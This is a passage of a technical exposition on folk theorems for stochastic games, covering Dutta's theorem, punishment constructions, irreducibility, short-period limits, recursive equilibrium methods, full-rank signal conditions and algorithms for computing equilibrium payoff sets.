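We can also compute the whole limit set. For any weights on the two players' payoffs, maximising the weighted sum is a one-person problem, so some pure stationary rule achieves the maximum. V is therefore the convex hull of the long-run payoffs from the 16 such rules, each of which picks one action pair in G and one in B. Removing payoffs that give either player less than 1/2 leaves a hexagon with corners (1/2, 1/2), (9/4, 1/2), (2, 3/2), (11/6, 11/6), (3/2, 2) and (1/2, 9/4). The players reach (2, 3/2), for instance, if both cooperate in G and only player 1 defects in B. By Dutta's theorem, E(δ) and E′(δ) converge to this hexagon from either starting state.

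### Why the theorem needs its premises

If the feasible set depends on the state, a player may be able to move to a state where the planned punishment is no longer possible. Suppose player 1 first chooses which of two games the players will repeat forever, and both players receive a payoff of zero in that period. One is the prisoner's dilemma from the one-state benchmark, where mutual cooperation gives payoffs of (1, 1) and mutual defection gives (0, 0). The other is the following game.

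| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: c | 2, 1 | 0, −3 |
| Player 1: d | 1, 0 | 0, −3 |

In this second game, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by playing b, and player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 by playing d. Both minmax payoffs are thus 0 in all three states. From the starting state, (1/2, 1/2) is feasible through the prisoner's dilemma and exceeds both minmax payoffs. But b lowers player 2's payoff so much that every payoff in the second game that gives player 2 at least 0 gives player 1 at least 1. Player 1 can therefore get at least δ by choosing the second game, so (1/2, 1/2) is not an equilibrium payoff for patient players.

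The folk theorem can fail when minmax payoffs vary with the state, even if the feasible set V does not. Suppose that in state X player 1 chooses between staying, which pays (1, 0), and moving to state Y, which pays (0, 3) for that stage. In Y both players earn 0, and player 2 decides whether to stay or return to X. Together they can divide their time as they like, so V is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3/2) from both states. If play starts in Y, the minmax payoffs are 0 for both players, and (1/2, 3/4) exceeds them. But in X player 1 can earn 1 at every stage by staying, and earns less by ever leaving. Player 1 therefore never leaves X, and player 2 gets 0 in every equilibrium.

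The need for full dimension is more surprising, since the one-state theorem for two players does not require it. Suppose two players take turns choosing A or B, and each choice stays in force until that player's next turn. Both players earn 1 in a period if both actions in force are A, and 0 otherwise. The state records who moves next and the other player's action in force. From every state, any common payoff between 0 and 1 is feasible in the long run, and each player's minmax payoff is 0, because the opponent can always choose B. But the players always earn the same payoff, so V is a line segment and lacks full dimension.

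Let w be the lowest subgame-perfect payoff when the action in force is A. The player about to move can choose A, earning 1 now and leaving A in force for the opponent's turn. So w ≥ (1 − δ) + δw, which gives w ≥ 1. If the action in force is B, the mover can choose A, earn 0 for one period, and secure at least δ overall. Every subgame-perfect payoff therefore tends to 1 as δ does. If both players chose at the same time, every payoff from 0 to 1 would be possible, because choosing B forever would be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. When the players take turns, choosing B forever is still a Nash equilibrium if play starts with B in force, but it relies on an empty threat, since a player who finds A in force gains by choosing A. So E(δ) and E′(δ) do not have the same limit in this game. Lagunoff and Matsui studied coordination games of this kind in 1997.

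In the one-state theorem for two players, both players punish each other at the same time, which here would mean both choosing B. But a player who chooses A instead changes the state, and the opponent then wants to choose A too. Yamamoto (2019), in *Stochastic games with hidden states*, explains that players in stochastic games can be strongly tempted to abandon mutual punishment, because the gain from deviating may depend on the state. Yamamoto therefore uses different punishments for the two players and assumes full dimension even with two players.

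### How the players punish a deviation

Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, note that if actions do not affect the state, one can simplify the problem by treating the periods spent in each state as a separate repeated game. They give a one-player example of why this otherwise fails. In the first state, one action gives a payoff of 1 and leads to a state with payoff 0, while the other gives 0 and leads to a state with payoff 3. Play then returns to the first state. A player who considered only the first state would choose the action that gives 1, but the other action is better whenever δ exceeds 1/3.

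Dutta's proof instead adapts the construction that Fudenberg and Maskin used for three or more players. Let v be the target payoff and m the pair of minmax payoffs. For each player i, choose a further payoff w(i) in the interior of V*, with which player i's punishment will end. Player i must get less from w(i) than from v, and less from w(i) than from the payoff with which the opponent's punishment ends:

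m₁ < w₁(1) < v₁ and w₁(1) < w₁(2), and likewise for player 2.

Full dimension makes this possible. In the dilemma with good and bad times, if the target is (1.7, 1.7), one can choose w(1) = (1, 1.5) and w(2) = (1.5, 1). Play then proceeds as follows.

1. The players follow a plan worth v.
2. If player 1 deviates, player 2 minmaxes player 1 for T periods, and player 1 replies as well as possible.
3. The players then follow a plan worth w(1) for the rest of the game.

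If player 1 deviates in step 3, the players go back to step 2. If player 2 deviates at any point, including by failing to punish, the players punish player 2 in the same way and end with w(2). Because V does not depend on the state, they can carry out each of these plans from whatever state the deviation leads to.

In the target phase, deviating can raise player 1's payoff for one period and may also lead to a better state, but the benefit of a better state fades. In the dilemma, starting to cooperate from G instead of B adds a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.4δ), which approaches 5/3 as δ approaches 1. The overall payoff weights this total by 1 − δ, so at δ = 0.99 the better state adds less than 0.02. But switching from v to w(1) lowers player 1's overall payoff by about v₁ − w₁(1), or 0.7 in the example, no matter how close δ is to 1.

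The punishment length T matters once the players are following w(1), because a deviation then only delays their return to the same plan. Each period of punishment lowers player 1's total payoff by about w₁(1) − m₁. T times this amount must exceed player 1's largest possible total gain from the deviation, including the gain from a better state. In the example, w₁(1) − m₁ is 1/2, so T must be more than twice that gain. *Stochastic Games with Hidden States* (Yamamoto 2018), the working-paper version of the 2019 article, derives a similar inequality for the punishment length.

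The minmax payoff is defined for a game that never ends, but the punishment lasts only T periods, and a short punishment that begins in a good state may be mild. In the dilemma, a punished player who starts in G earns 1 in the first period and 1/2 on average in each later period, so the average over T periods is 1/2 + 1/(2T). More generally, Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem on values implies that, as T grows, the lowest T-period average to which player 2 can hold player 1 approaches the limit minmax payoff. Because there are finitely many states, a single T is long enough for every starting state.

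T has to be fixed before δ approaches 1. Punishing for T periods may lower player 2's overall payoff, but by at most an amount proportional to (1 − δ)T, which vanishes when T is fixed. Refusing to punish leads to w(2) instead of w(1), and that difference does not vanish. If T grew so fast that δᵀ went to 0, then, as Yamamoto points out, the players would no longer care what came after the punishment, and the promise of w(1) would not induce player 2 to punish.

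When the harshest punishment of player 1 requires player 2 to randomize over actions, player 2 may prefer some of those actions because they give a higher payoff now or make a better state more likely. As in the one-state theorem, the players keep player 2 indifferent by adjusting player 2's later payoff in w(1) according to the actions player 2 took. The adjustments are small, since they only have to offset gains made over T periods. But they must change player 2's payoff without weakening the punishment of player 1, so it must be possible to vary the two players' payoffs separately near w(1).

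If players could observe the lotteries themselves, these adjustments would be unnecessary. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, note that in this case Dutta can replace full dimension with a weaker condition called payoff asymmetry. It requires only two payoffs, w(1) to punish player 1 and w(2) to punish player 2, such that each player does worse under their own punishment than under the other's. If two players always divide a fixed sum, V is a line segment and lacks full dimension. Payoff asymmetry still holds, because whatever one player loses, the other gains. Payoff asymmetry fails in the coordination game above, where the players always receive the same payoff.

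The construction also requires that players always have enough time left to punish deviations. Marlats gives a two-state game that satisfies Dutta's premises and in which (4, 2.5) is feasible and individually rational. But if the game has a known last period, every subgame-perfect equilibrium starting from the better state pays close to (3, 2) when the horizon is long. The players cannot deter deviations near the end, and this changes what they can sustain in earlier periods, back to the first.

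### When the starting state stops mattering

Dutta's first two premises concern the long-run payoffs, which may be hard to compute, so a condition on the transitions themselves is useful. Fudenberg and Yamamoto call a game irreducible despite player i if any state can be reached from any other through a chain of states in which the other players can give every step a positive probability whatever player i does. The game is irreducible if this holds for each player i. No single player can then prevent the others from eventually reaching any state. The dilemma with good and bad times is irreducible, because each state turns into the other with probability at least 0.1 whatever the players do.

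To see why irreducibility makes the starting state irrelevant, suppose that player i's opponent chooses every action with equal probability in every state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto show that there is then a probability p > 0 such that play reaches any chosen state from any other within |K| periods with probability at least p, whatever player i does. Here |K| is the number of states. If play has not arrived after |K| periods, the opponent keeps going and has the same chance again, so the expected wait is at most |K|/p periods. If M is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in a single period, the wait costs at most

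(1 − δ) M |K| / p,

which goes to 0 as δ approaches 1. Two players who want to maximise some weighted sum of their payoffs can therefore first move to the state from which they can do best, at negligible cost. Likewise, a punisher can drive play to the state in which the victim's minmax payoff is lowest, and minmax the victim from there. Both the feasible set and the minmax payoffs are thus the same from every state in the limit.

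Whether a game is irreducible can depend on how we describe it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that if the state records the players' last actions, the game is no longer irreducible, because a player can prevent some states by never choosing the corresponding action. They recommend using as few states as possible.

In games where players take turns, the action in force affects payoffs and must be part of the state. Hörner and colleagues observe that these games are therefore not irreducible, although the limit set of equilibrium payoffs does not depend on the initial state. Suppose that the players in the one-state prisoner's dilemma take turns. A player who always defects prevents the game from reaching any state in which that player's last action was to cooperate. But an action in force in the initial state affects payoffs only until its owner next moves, so it does not affect the long-run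 feasible set or minmax payoffs. Always defecting still guarantees a long-run payoff of at least 0, and an opponent who always defects can hold a player to 0. V still has the same four corners, since the players can keep any action pair in force permanently. Dutta's theorem then gives the same limit set as when they move simultaneously.

Marlats gives an example in which the players move simultaneously and each of the three states is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle state, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Play leaves this state only if both players cooperate, so either player can keep it there forever by defecting, and the game is not irreducible. Yet the minmax payoff is 1 from all three states, because each player can bring play to the middle state and then defect forever, which guarantees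 at least 1, and the opponent can hold the player to 1 in the long run.

Yamamoto gives weaker sufficient conditions, one for each premise. The feasible set does not depend on the starting state if the players can together reach every state from every other, except for temporary states that play eventually leaves for good whatever the players do. A player's minmax payoff is the same from every state if, for each state, either the opponent can force play to reach it, or the player can escape from it to a state that the opponent can force. If the opponent can force play into the player's worst state, the player is no better off starting anywhere else. If the opponent cannot, the player can leave that state, so starting there is no worse than starting in the states the player can escape to. Neither condition implies the other. In the game with states X and Y, the players can together move between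 the two, so the feasible set is the same from both. But player 1 can refuse to leave X and cannot escape from Y on their own, and the minmax payoff differs.

Dutta's proof constructs the equilibrium strategies explicitly. Fudenberg and Yamamoto, and Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011), later used recursive methods to prove folk theorems that also hold when players see only signals of each other's actions, provided the signals are informative enough.

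### Patient players or short periods

The discount factor can be close to 1 because the players care a lot about the distant future or because little time passes between decisions. The reason doesn't matter in a repeated game with one state, but it does with several states, because Dutta's limit holds the transition probabilities per period fixed. In the dilemma, bad times last two periods on average, and two periods carry about 2% of the total weight at δ = 0.99 and 0.2% at δ = 0.999. As δ approaches 1, the players care less about how long they wait for the state to change.

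This is a natural assumption if the players are very patient. But firms may adjust their research spending every day while breakthroughs happen only once every few years. As periods become shorter, the probability of a breakthrough in each one should fall. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study this limit. They fix the players' discount rate and the rate at which the state changes over time, and let the period length go to 0. The discount factor per period still approaches 1, but the discounted wait for a new state does not vanish.

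We can apply this to the dilemma by treating its transition probabilities as rates per unit of time. G turns to B at rate 0.1 if both players cooperate and 0.5 otherwise, B turns to G at rate 0.5, and the players discount at rate 1. When periods are very short, always cooperating is worth about 1.94 starting from G and 1.31 starting from B, whereas Dutta's limit is 11/6 from both. Always defecting is still the harshest punishment, and it is worth 0.75 from G and 0.25 from B instead of 1/2 from both. The equilibrium payoffs therefore depend on the starting state even as the period length goes to zero.

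Pęski and Wiseman need a different notion of what is feasible and individually rational. Suppose that the players use actions i and j in state k until the state changes, and let x(k′) be a player's payoff from then on if the new state is k′. If u is the player's payoff per period and γ(k′) is the rate at which play moves to k′ under these actions, relative to the discount rate, the player gets

[u(k, i, j) + Σ γ(k′) x(k′)] / [1 + Σ γ(k′)],

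where the sums run over the states other than k. This combines what the player earns before the change with the value of what follows it.

Pęski and Wiseman assign a set of payoffs F(k) to each state k. They call the collection of these sets self-feasible if every payoff in F(k) is a weighted average of payoffs given by this formula, with later payoffs taken from the sets assigned to the new states. The collection is self-individually rational if every payoff in F(k) gives each player at least the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to when later payoffs must come from the assigned sets. There is a largest collection with both properties, and it contains all limits of equilibrium payoffs. For almost all games with finitely many states in which every set in this collection has full dimension, each set is exactly the limit of the equilibrium payoff sets from its state. This exact result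 also requires that players can detect deviations well enough, which they can if they observe each other's actions.

This differs from Dutta's notion of individual rationality because it restricts later payoffs. In Dutta's limit, a player's minmax payoff is what the opponent can hold the player to by punishing forever, through any number of changes of state. In the short-period limit, a threat about what happens after the next change of state counts only if the threatened payoffs are themselves possible in equilibrium. Pęski and Wiseman show that a plan may not be an equilibrium outcome even if it gives both players at least their ordinary minmax payoffs after every history.

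On the other hand, their theorem does not require irreducibility, so it applies even if the first firm to make a breakthrough captures the market forever. Short periods can also make cooperation possible where patience alone does not. In the prisoner's dilemma with an absorbing state, no discount factor sustains mutual cooperation if a single defection is certain to give player 1 a payoff of 1.2 forever. Suppose instead that the switch to the absorbing state happens at rate 1 while player 1 is defecting against a cooperating opponent, so that one period of defection triggers it with probability 1 − δ. If play has not switched, both players defect from then on, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Defecting is then worth (1 − δ)(2 + 1.2δ) to player 1, compared with 1 for cooperating, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once δ exceeds about 0.64. When periods are short, player 2 can respond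 to the defection before the switch is likely to happen.

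## Calculating the limit set, and what changes when actions are seen only through signals

Dutta's proof builds an equilibrium for one target payoff at a time and requires that players see a deviation when it happens. Another method is to look for the whole set of equilibrium payoffs at once. This method also works when players see only a noisy signal of each other's actions. When they see the actions themselves, it gives a result for games that are not irreducible.

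### Splitting a payoff into today and tomorrow

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti developed the method for games with one state. An equilibrium payoff v is a weighted average of today's payoff, with weight 1 − δ, and a continuation payoff, with weight δ. The continuation payoff is itself an equilibrium payoff of the same game. A bounded set W of payoff pairs is self-generating if every v in W can be written as such an average, using continuation payoffs from W that may depend on what happened today and that give neither player a reason to deviate.

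Every payoff in a self-generating set W is an equilibrium payoff. Starting from a payoff v in W, the players take the actions that go with it and move to a continuation payoff in W, which has its own actions and continuation payoffs, and so on forever. No player gains from deviating at a single date, and with discounting this also rules out gains from longer deviations.

In the one-state prisoner's dilemma, the points (1, 1) and (0, 0) form a self-generating set when δ is at least 1/2. The players generate (0, 0) by defecting today and continuing with (0, 0). They generate (1, 1) by cooperating today and continuing with (1, 1) if both cooperated and with (0, 0) otherwise. This is the earlier threat of permanent defection, so the threshold for δ is the same. The set of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest self-generating set.

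The argument also works if the players see a public signal y, whose probabilities depend on the actions, instead of each other's actions. Continuation payoffs can then depend on y but not on the actions themselves. The argument applies to perfect public equilibria, in which strategies depend only on past signals and states and form a Nash equilibrium after every public history. If players also used their private knowledge of their own past actions, they could disagree about what has happened so far. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that the set of all Nash or sequential equilibrium payoffs need not split into current and continuation payoffs in this way. When the signal is the action pair itself, the restriction to public strategies has no effect, and the perfect public equilibrium payoffs are E′(δ).

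With several states, the continuation payoff must be an equilibrium payoff of the game that starts in tomorrow's state, so we need one set W(k) for each state k. In the dilemma with good and bad times, at δ = 0.9, permanent cooperation gives each player about 1.86 starting from G and 1.70 starting from B, while permanent defection gives 0.55 and 0.45. The two payoffs from G and the two from B are self-generating only when taken together.

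### Waiting for the state to return

Fudenberg and Yamamoto need only a single set because they choose one state k and treat the time until play next returns to k as one long period. A payoff from k is then what the players earn before the return plus a discounted continuation payoff from the return onward. They call a set W return-generating if every payoff in W splits in this way, with continuation payoffs in W, and no player gains by deviating at any date before the return. Every payoff in a bounded return-generating set is an equilibrium payoff from k, and the set of all equilibrium payoffs from k is the largest such set. This holds for every δ, whether or not the game is irreducible.

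In their proof of the folk theorem, the players follow stationary strategies until the game returns to its initial state. They record the signals along the way, but the signals affect play only at the return, through the choice of continuation payoff. In an irreducible game the expected wait is bounded, so the reward or punishment does not come too late.

In a one-state game, if a convex set W generates v at some δ, it also generates v at every higher δ, because we can move the continuation payoffs closer to v. This can fail with more than one state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give a counterexample with one player and two states that alternate whatever the player does. The first state pays 1 and the second pays 0, so the discounted average over one round trip is 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 1/2 this average is 2/3, and a continuation payoff of 2/3 generates 2/3. At δ = 0.9 the average is only 0.53, and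 generating 2/3 takes a continuation payoff of about 0.70. Their proof therefore has to check that a set generates itself at all δ above a threshold.

### One state: a bound for each direction

For one state, Fudenberg and Levine found a way in 1994 to calculate the limit set without constructing strategies. Choose weights λ = (λ₁, λ₂) for the two players, which may be negative, and let v be the equilibrium payoff with the largest weighted sum λ·v = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂. The continuation payoff w(y) after signal y is also an equilibrium payoff, so λ·w(y) ≤ λ·v. Now rescale the change in payoff:

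x(y) = [δ/(1 − δ)] (w(y) − v).

Since v is (1 − δ) times today's payoff u plus δ times the average of w(y), it also equals u plus the average of x(y). So v is a Nash equilibrium payoff of a one-shot game in which the players receive u + x(y), and λ·x(y) ≤ 0 for every signal y. Neither condition depends on δ. The largest λ·v that satisfies both is therefore an upper bound on equilibrium payoffs in direction λ at every δ. If the set of payoffs that satisfy the bounds in all directions has a nonempty interior, it is the limit set.

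The limit set may be smaller than the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs. Suppose that in the one-state prisoner's dilemma the players see only whether a joint project succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.6 if one does and 0.3 if neither does, and the payoffs in the table are averages over success and failure. A player who defects gains 1 today and raises the probability of failure by 0.3. To keep both players cooperating, each player's x must be at least 10/3 lower after failure than after success. With weights of 1/2, the average of the two players' x cannot exceed 0 after success, so it is at most −10/3 after failure. The project fails with probability 0.1 even if both cooperate, which lowers the players' average payoff by at least 1/3, from 1 to at most 2/3, however patient they are. No other actions give a higher bound.

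The loss arises because failure does not reveal who defected, so both players must be punished. Kim and Obara (2023), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, note that such group punishments are unavoidable in symmetric games where the signals do not distinguish one player's deviation from the other's. If the signals did distinguish the deviations, the punishment could transfer continuation payoff from the suspected player to the other, and λ·x would stay at 0.

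### Several states: adding up around a cycle

Hörner and colleagues extended this calculation to several states. The condition λ·x(y) ≤ 0 then no longer holds, because tomorrow's state may be better than today's. Let v(k) be the equilibrium payoff from state k with the largest weighted sum, let w(k′, y) be the continuation payoff when play moves to k′ and the signal is y, and let

x(k → k′, y) = [δ/(1 − δ)] (w(k′, y) − v(k)).

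We know that λ·w(k′, y) ≤ λ·v(k′), but λ·w(k′, y) can still exceed λ·v(k). For example, in the dilemma with good and bad times, cooperation is worth (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.4δ) more when play starts in G than when it starts in B. When the state moves from B to G, each player's x is therefore δ/(1 − 0.4δ), which approaches 5/3 as δ approaches 1.

When times get worse, x approaches −5/3, and the two changes cancel. The same thing happens along any path that returns to its first state. Play enters each state on such a path as often as it leaves it, so the sum of the changes λ·(w(k′, y) − v(k)) equals the sum of the terms λ·(w(k′, y) − v(k′)). None of these terms is positive, so the sum of λ·x around a cycle is at most 0, even if λ·x is positive at some steps.

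For each direction λ, the program of Hörner and colleagues maximizes λ·v over a single payoff v and numbers x, subject to two conditions. We write p(k′, y | k, i, j) for the probability that actions i and j in state k lead to state k′ and signal y.

- In every state k, v is a Nash equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game with payoffs u(k, i, j) + Σ p(k′, y | k, i, j) x(k → k′, y), where the sum runs over k′ and y.
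- For every set T of states, every permutation φ of T and every choice of a signal y(k) for each k in T, the sum of λ·x(k → φ(k), y(k)) over T is at most 0.

Every permutation consists of separate cycles, so the second condition covers each cycle of states that visits no state twice. With two states there are three such cycles: staying in the first, staying in the second, and going from one to the other and back. With three states there are eight. Once we fix the players' lotteries over actions, the program is linear.

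In the dilemma with good and bad times, suppose the weights are both 1/2, both players cooperate, and each player's x is 5/3 when the state moves from B to G, −5/3 when it moves from G to B, and 0 when it stays the same. The one-shot payoff is then 2 − 0.1 · 5/3 = 11/6 in G and 1 + 0.5 · 5/3 = 11/6 in B, so a single v fits both states. A defector would get 13/6 in G and 17/6 in B. Since the players see defections, we can lower the defector's x by 1, which removes the gain in both states. The program's value is therefore at least 11/6, and it cannot be higher because no feasible long-run payoffs have a higher average.

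Let b(λ) be the value of the program. The payoffs with λ·v ≤ b(λ) form a half-plane, and H is the intersection of these half-planes over all directions λ. Hörner and colleagues prove the following for every finite stochastic game with observed states and public signals:

- At every δ, any payoff that is a perfect public equilibrium payoff from every starting state belongs to H.
- If H has a nonempty interior, any smooth, compact and convex set inside that interior consists of equilibrium payoffs from every starting state when δ is close enough to 1.

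If H has an interior, the set of payoffs that the players can sustain from every starting state converges to H. If, in addition, the distance between the equilibrium payoff sets from any two starting states tends to 0, the set from each state also converges to H. At a fixed δ, an equilibrium payoff from a particular state may still lie outside H. For example, at δ = 0.9, cooperation in the dilemma gives each player 1.86 starting from G, which is more than 11/6.

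### Why the proof uses blocks of stages

To prove the second result, take a smooth convex set Z in the interior of H. We want to generate each point z of Z using continuation payoffs in Z. The difficult case is when z is on the boundary of Z. Let λ be the direction that points straight out of Z at z. Because z is in the interior of H, the program has a solution v with λ·v > λ·z + ε for some ε > 0.

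With one state, the continuation payoffs built from this solution lie below z in direction λ by at least about (1 − δ)ε, and they differ from z perpendicular to λ by at most a constant multiple of 1 − δ. At that scale a smooth boundary is almost flat when δ is close to 1, so the continuation payoffs are inside Z. With several states, a move to a better state can push the continuation payoff above z in direction λ and out of Z.

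Hörner and colleagues therefore let the players follow the solution for a block of n stages and require only that the continuation payoff at the end of the block is in Z. Any path of states can be cut into cycles and at most |K| leftover steps. The cycles add nothing positive, apart from a small discounting error. The leftover steps add at most a fixed amount however long the block is, while the gain of ε builds up at every stage.

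For the cooperative solution above in the dilemma, the worst case is a block that starts in B and ends in G, which has a leftover of 5/3. If ε is 0.1, 17 transitions are enough, because 17 · 0.1 is greater than 5/3. The block length must be fixed before δ approaches 1, so that discounting within the block becomes negligible. Fudenberg and Yamamoto observe that looking a fixed number of stages ahead is enough for the limit, but need not give the exact equilibrium payoff set at a fixed δ, which return generation does give.

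### When signals identify the deviator

The program's value is easy to find if the signals are informative enough. Each combination of player, state and opponent's behaviour defines a matrix with one row for each of the player's actions. Each row lists the probabilities of all combinations of next state and signal.

A pair of (possibly random) actions has individual full rank for a player if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent, so that no action produces the same evidence as a mixture of the player's other actions. The pair has pairwise full rank if stacking the two players' matrices gives a matrix of rank |I| + |J| − 1, where |I| and |J| are the players' numbers of actions. This is the highest possible rank, because averaging player 1's rows with the weights of player 1's lottery gives the same probabilities as averaging player 2's rows with player 2's weights. Pairwise full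 rank means that the rows have no other linear relation, so the evidence distinguishes deviations by player 1 from deviations by player 2.

In the joint project, when one player cooperates, the other player's rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Individual full rank holds, but pairwise full rank fails because it requires a rank of 3, and a matrix with two columns has a rank of at most 2.

Let F* be the set of payoffs that are feasible in the limit from every state and give each player at least their limit minmax payoff in every state. Hörner and colleagues prove that H = F* if, in every state, all pairs of pure actions have individual full rank for both players and some pair of lotteries has pairwise full rank. When both players' payoffs count, pairwise full rank makes it possible to provide incentives through rewards that transfer payoff between the players without changing the weighted sum,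 so only feasibility limits b(λ). In the direction that minimizes one player's payoff, the lower limit on that payoff is the player's highest minmax payoff over all states.

Both conditions always hold when actions are observed, because the signal is then the action pair itself. Suppose the players intend to play (i, j). Varying player 1's action produces the signals (i′, j), one for each action i′, and varying player 2's produces the signals (i, j′). The two lists share only (i, j), so together they contain |I| + |J| − 1 different signals. Rows that put their weight on different signals are linearly independent, which gives both kinds of full rank.

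It follows that in any finite game with observed actions, if F* has a nonempty interior, every payoff in that interior is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff from every starting state when δ is close enough to 1. The game need not be irreducible. In the earlier example, player 1 first chooses which of two games the players will repeat forever, so there are three states and play never returns to the first. All the minmax payoffs are 0. The payoffs that are feasible and individually rational in both games form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (3/2, 0) and (4/3, 1/3), and they are also feasible from the starting state. So patient players can sustain, for example, (1.3, 0.1) from all three states.

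The theorem does not cover payoffs that the players can sustain from some states but not from others, such as (1, 1), which patient players can sustain once they are in the prisoner's dilemma. If a game has an absorbing state with a fixed payoff, F* contains at most one point and has no interior, so the theorem gives no information.

### Two states and no signals of actions

The next state can be evidence of what a player did. An example from Hörner and colleagues has two states and no signals other than the state. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. Each chooses L or R.

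| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in state 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Payoffs in state 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Chance that the state stays the same | 1/10 | 9/10 |

Choosing R lowers the acting player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. It also tends to keep play in the state where the acting player has to make this sacrifice.

The four pure stationary rules give the corners of the feasible set. If both players always choose L, the payoffs are (1, 1). If both choose R, play spends half its time in each state, which gives (3/2, 3/2). If player 1 chooses L and player 2 chooses R, play leaves state 1 with probability 9/10 and state 2 with probability 1/10, so it spends a tenth of its time in state 1. The payoffs are then (1/10)(1, 1) + (9/10)(3, 0) = (2.8, 0.1), and the reverse choices give (0.1, 2.8).

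Each player's minmax payoff is 1, because a player who always chooses L gets at least 1 in both states, and an opponent who always chooses L holds the player to at most 1. We therefore keep the part of the feasible set where both payoffs are at least 1. Player 2's payoff falls to 1 at 5/14 of the way along the edge from (3/2, 3/2) to (2.8, 0.1), where player 1 gets 3/2 + (5/14)(1.3) = 55/28. By symmetry, F* has the corners (1, 1), (3/2, 3/2), (55/28, 1) and (1, 55/28).

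The full-rank conditions hold once we adjust them for one player having only a single action in each state. The acting player's rows, (1/10, 9/10) and (9/10, 1/10), are linearly independent. The game is also irreducible, so the equilibrium payoff set converges to F* for both starting states.

Solving the program with equal weights at (3/2, 3/2) shows how the incentives work. In state 1, player 1's x is 1.625 if the state stays the same and 0.375 if it changes, and player 2's x is the negative of player 1's. Player 1 gets 0.9 · 1.625 + 0.1 · 0.375 = 1.5 from R and 1 + 0.1 · 1.625 + 0.9 · 0.375 = 1.5 from L, so player 1 is willing to choose R. Player 2 then gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. State 2 works the same way with the roles reversed. The two players' x always add up to 0, so every cycle satisfies the condition.

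At δ = 0.99, these numbers mean that player 1's continuation payoff rises by about 0.016 if play stays in state 1 and by 0.004 if it leaves. The players can approach (3/2, 3/2) but not reach it, because their payoffs add up to 3 only if they choose R in every period, which leaves no way to reward them for choosing R.

Now suppose that the probability of staying is the same after L and R. Then neither the next state nor anything else contains information about the action. Choosing R lowers the acting player's current payoff by 1 and cannot affect anything that happens later. Both players therefore choose L, and (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff at every δ.

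### How much the signals have to reveal

Fudenberg and Yamamoto also prove a folk theorem with public signals, but their rank conditions are stronger. They require a chain of transitions from each state to every other such that the signal y identifies deviations given each transition in the chain. They need this because, in their construction, a player earns a bonus only if play follows a specified chain back to the starting state, and the size of the bonus depends on the signals along the way. The two-state example violates their conditions because it has no signals apart from the state. Hörner and colleagues let the players draw inferences from the next state and the signal together.

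If actions do not affect the state, and the signal and the next state are independent, the players learn about actions only from the signal. Hörner and colleagues show that, for irreducible transitions, H then depends on the transition probabilities only through the long-run share of time in each state. For given shares, the limit is the same whether the state changes every other period or once in a hundred, even if the folk theorem fails.

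More informative signals never reduce the set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs in one-state games, at any δ, but they can reduce it at a fixed δ when there are several states. Kim and Obara explain that the next state may be evidence that someone defected, but also a state in which the other players cannot punish severely enough. They prove that, given full dimension, more informative signals never shrink the limit of the set of payoffs that players can sustain from every state.

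The limit set is at least as large with a precise signal that arrives only occasionally as with a noisier one that arrives every period, because very patient players can ignore the periods without a signal and wait for the precise one. At a fixed δ, the noisier signal may be more useful.

Informative signals are not always enough if some participants do not care about the future. Hörner and colleagues consider two political parties that alternate in power and households that care only about the current period. The party in power either honours the tax rate or confiscates everything, and the households do not observe its choice. They produce an output of 1 only if they expect the party to honour the tax rate often enough. Suppose that production costs 1/4 and the tax rate is 1/2. The households then produce if the probability of honouring is at least 1/2. A party stays in power with probability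 0.9 if it honours the tax rate and 0.1 if it confiscates.

A party could earn 0.75 per period in power by confiscating half the time. If households produced only under that party, the party would average about 0.48 in the long run. But it must also be willing to honour the tax rate, which earns it 0.5 less today and raises its probability of staying in power by 0.8. In the direction that counts only this party's payoff, x is at most 0 if the party stays in power. To make the party willing to honour the rate, x must therefore be at most −0.5/0.8 = −0.625 if it loses power. Honouring is then worth at most 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.625, or about 0.44, and the party can get no more than this in the limit as players become very patient.

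### Computing the set at a given δ

H does not show how patient the players have to be. For a given δ and observed actions, we can instead apply self-generation repeatedly, with one set of payoffs for each state. We start with sets large enough to contain every possible payoff. In each state, we then keep only the payoffs that some action pair generates from the current sets without a profitable deviation. A player who deviates receives their worst payoff in the set for the next state. As we repeat this step, the sets shrink towards the equilibrium payoff sets.

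Yeltekin, Cai and Judd (2017), in *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, carry this out with polygons, for pure strategies with a public lottery. In each round they solve a linear program for every state, action pair and direction. One sequence of polygons shrinks from outside and always contains every equilibrium payoff. Another grows from inside, starting from sets that generate themselves, and contains only equilibrium payoffs. The error is at most the gap between the outer and inner polygons. This bound is useful because the equilibrium payoff set can change abruptly with δ, as it does at δ = 1/2 in the one-state prisoner's dilemma.

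*Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) gives a faster method, which builds on the one-state algorithm in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring* (Abreu and Sannikov, 2014). The method updates payoffs one period at a time only when an incentive constraint binds, meaning that a player is on the verge of deviating. Otherwise, it solves directly for the value of repeating the same rule. A three-player example in the *Supplement to "Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring"* (2020) takes about 3 seconds, compared with more than three and a half minutes for an older algorithm.

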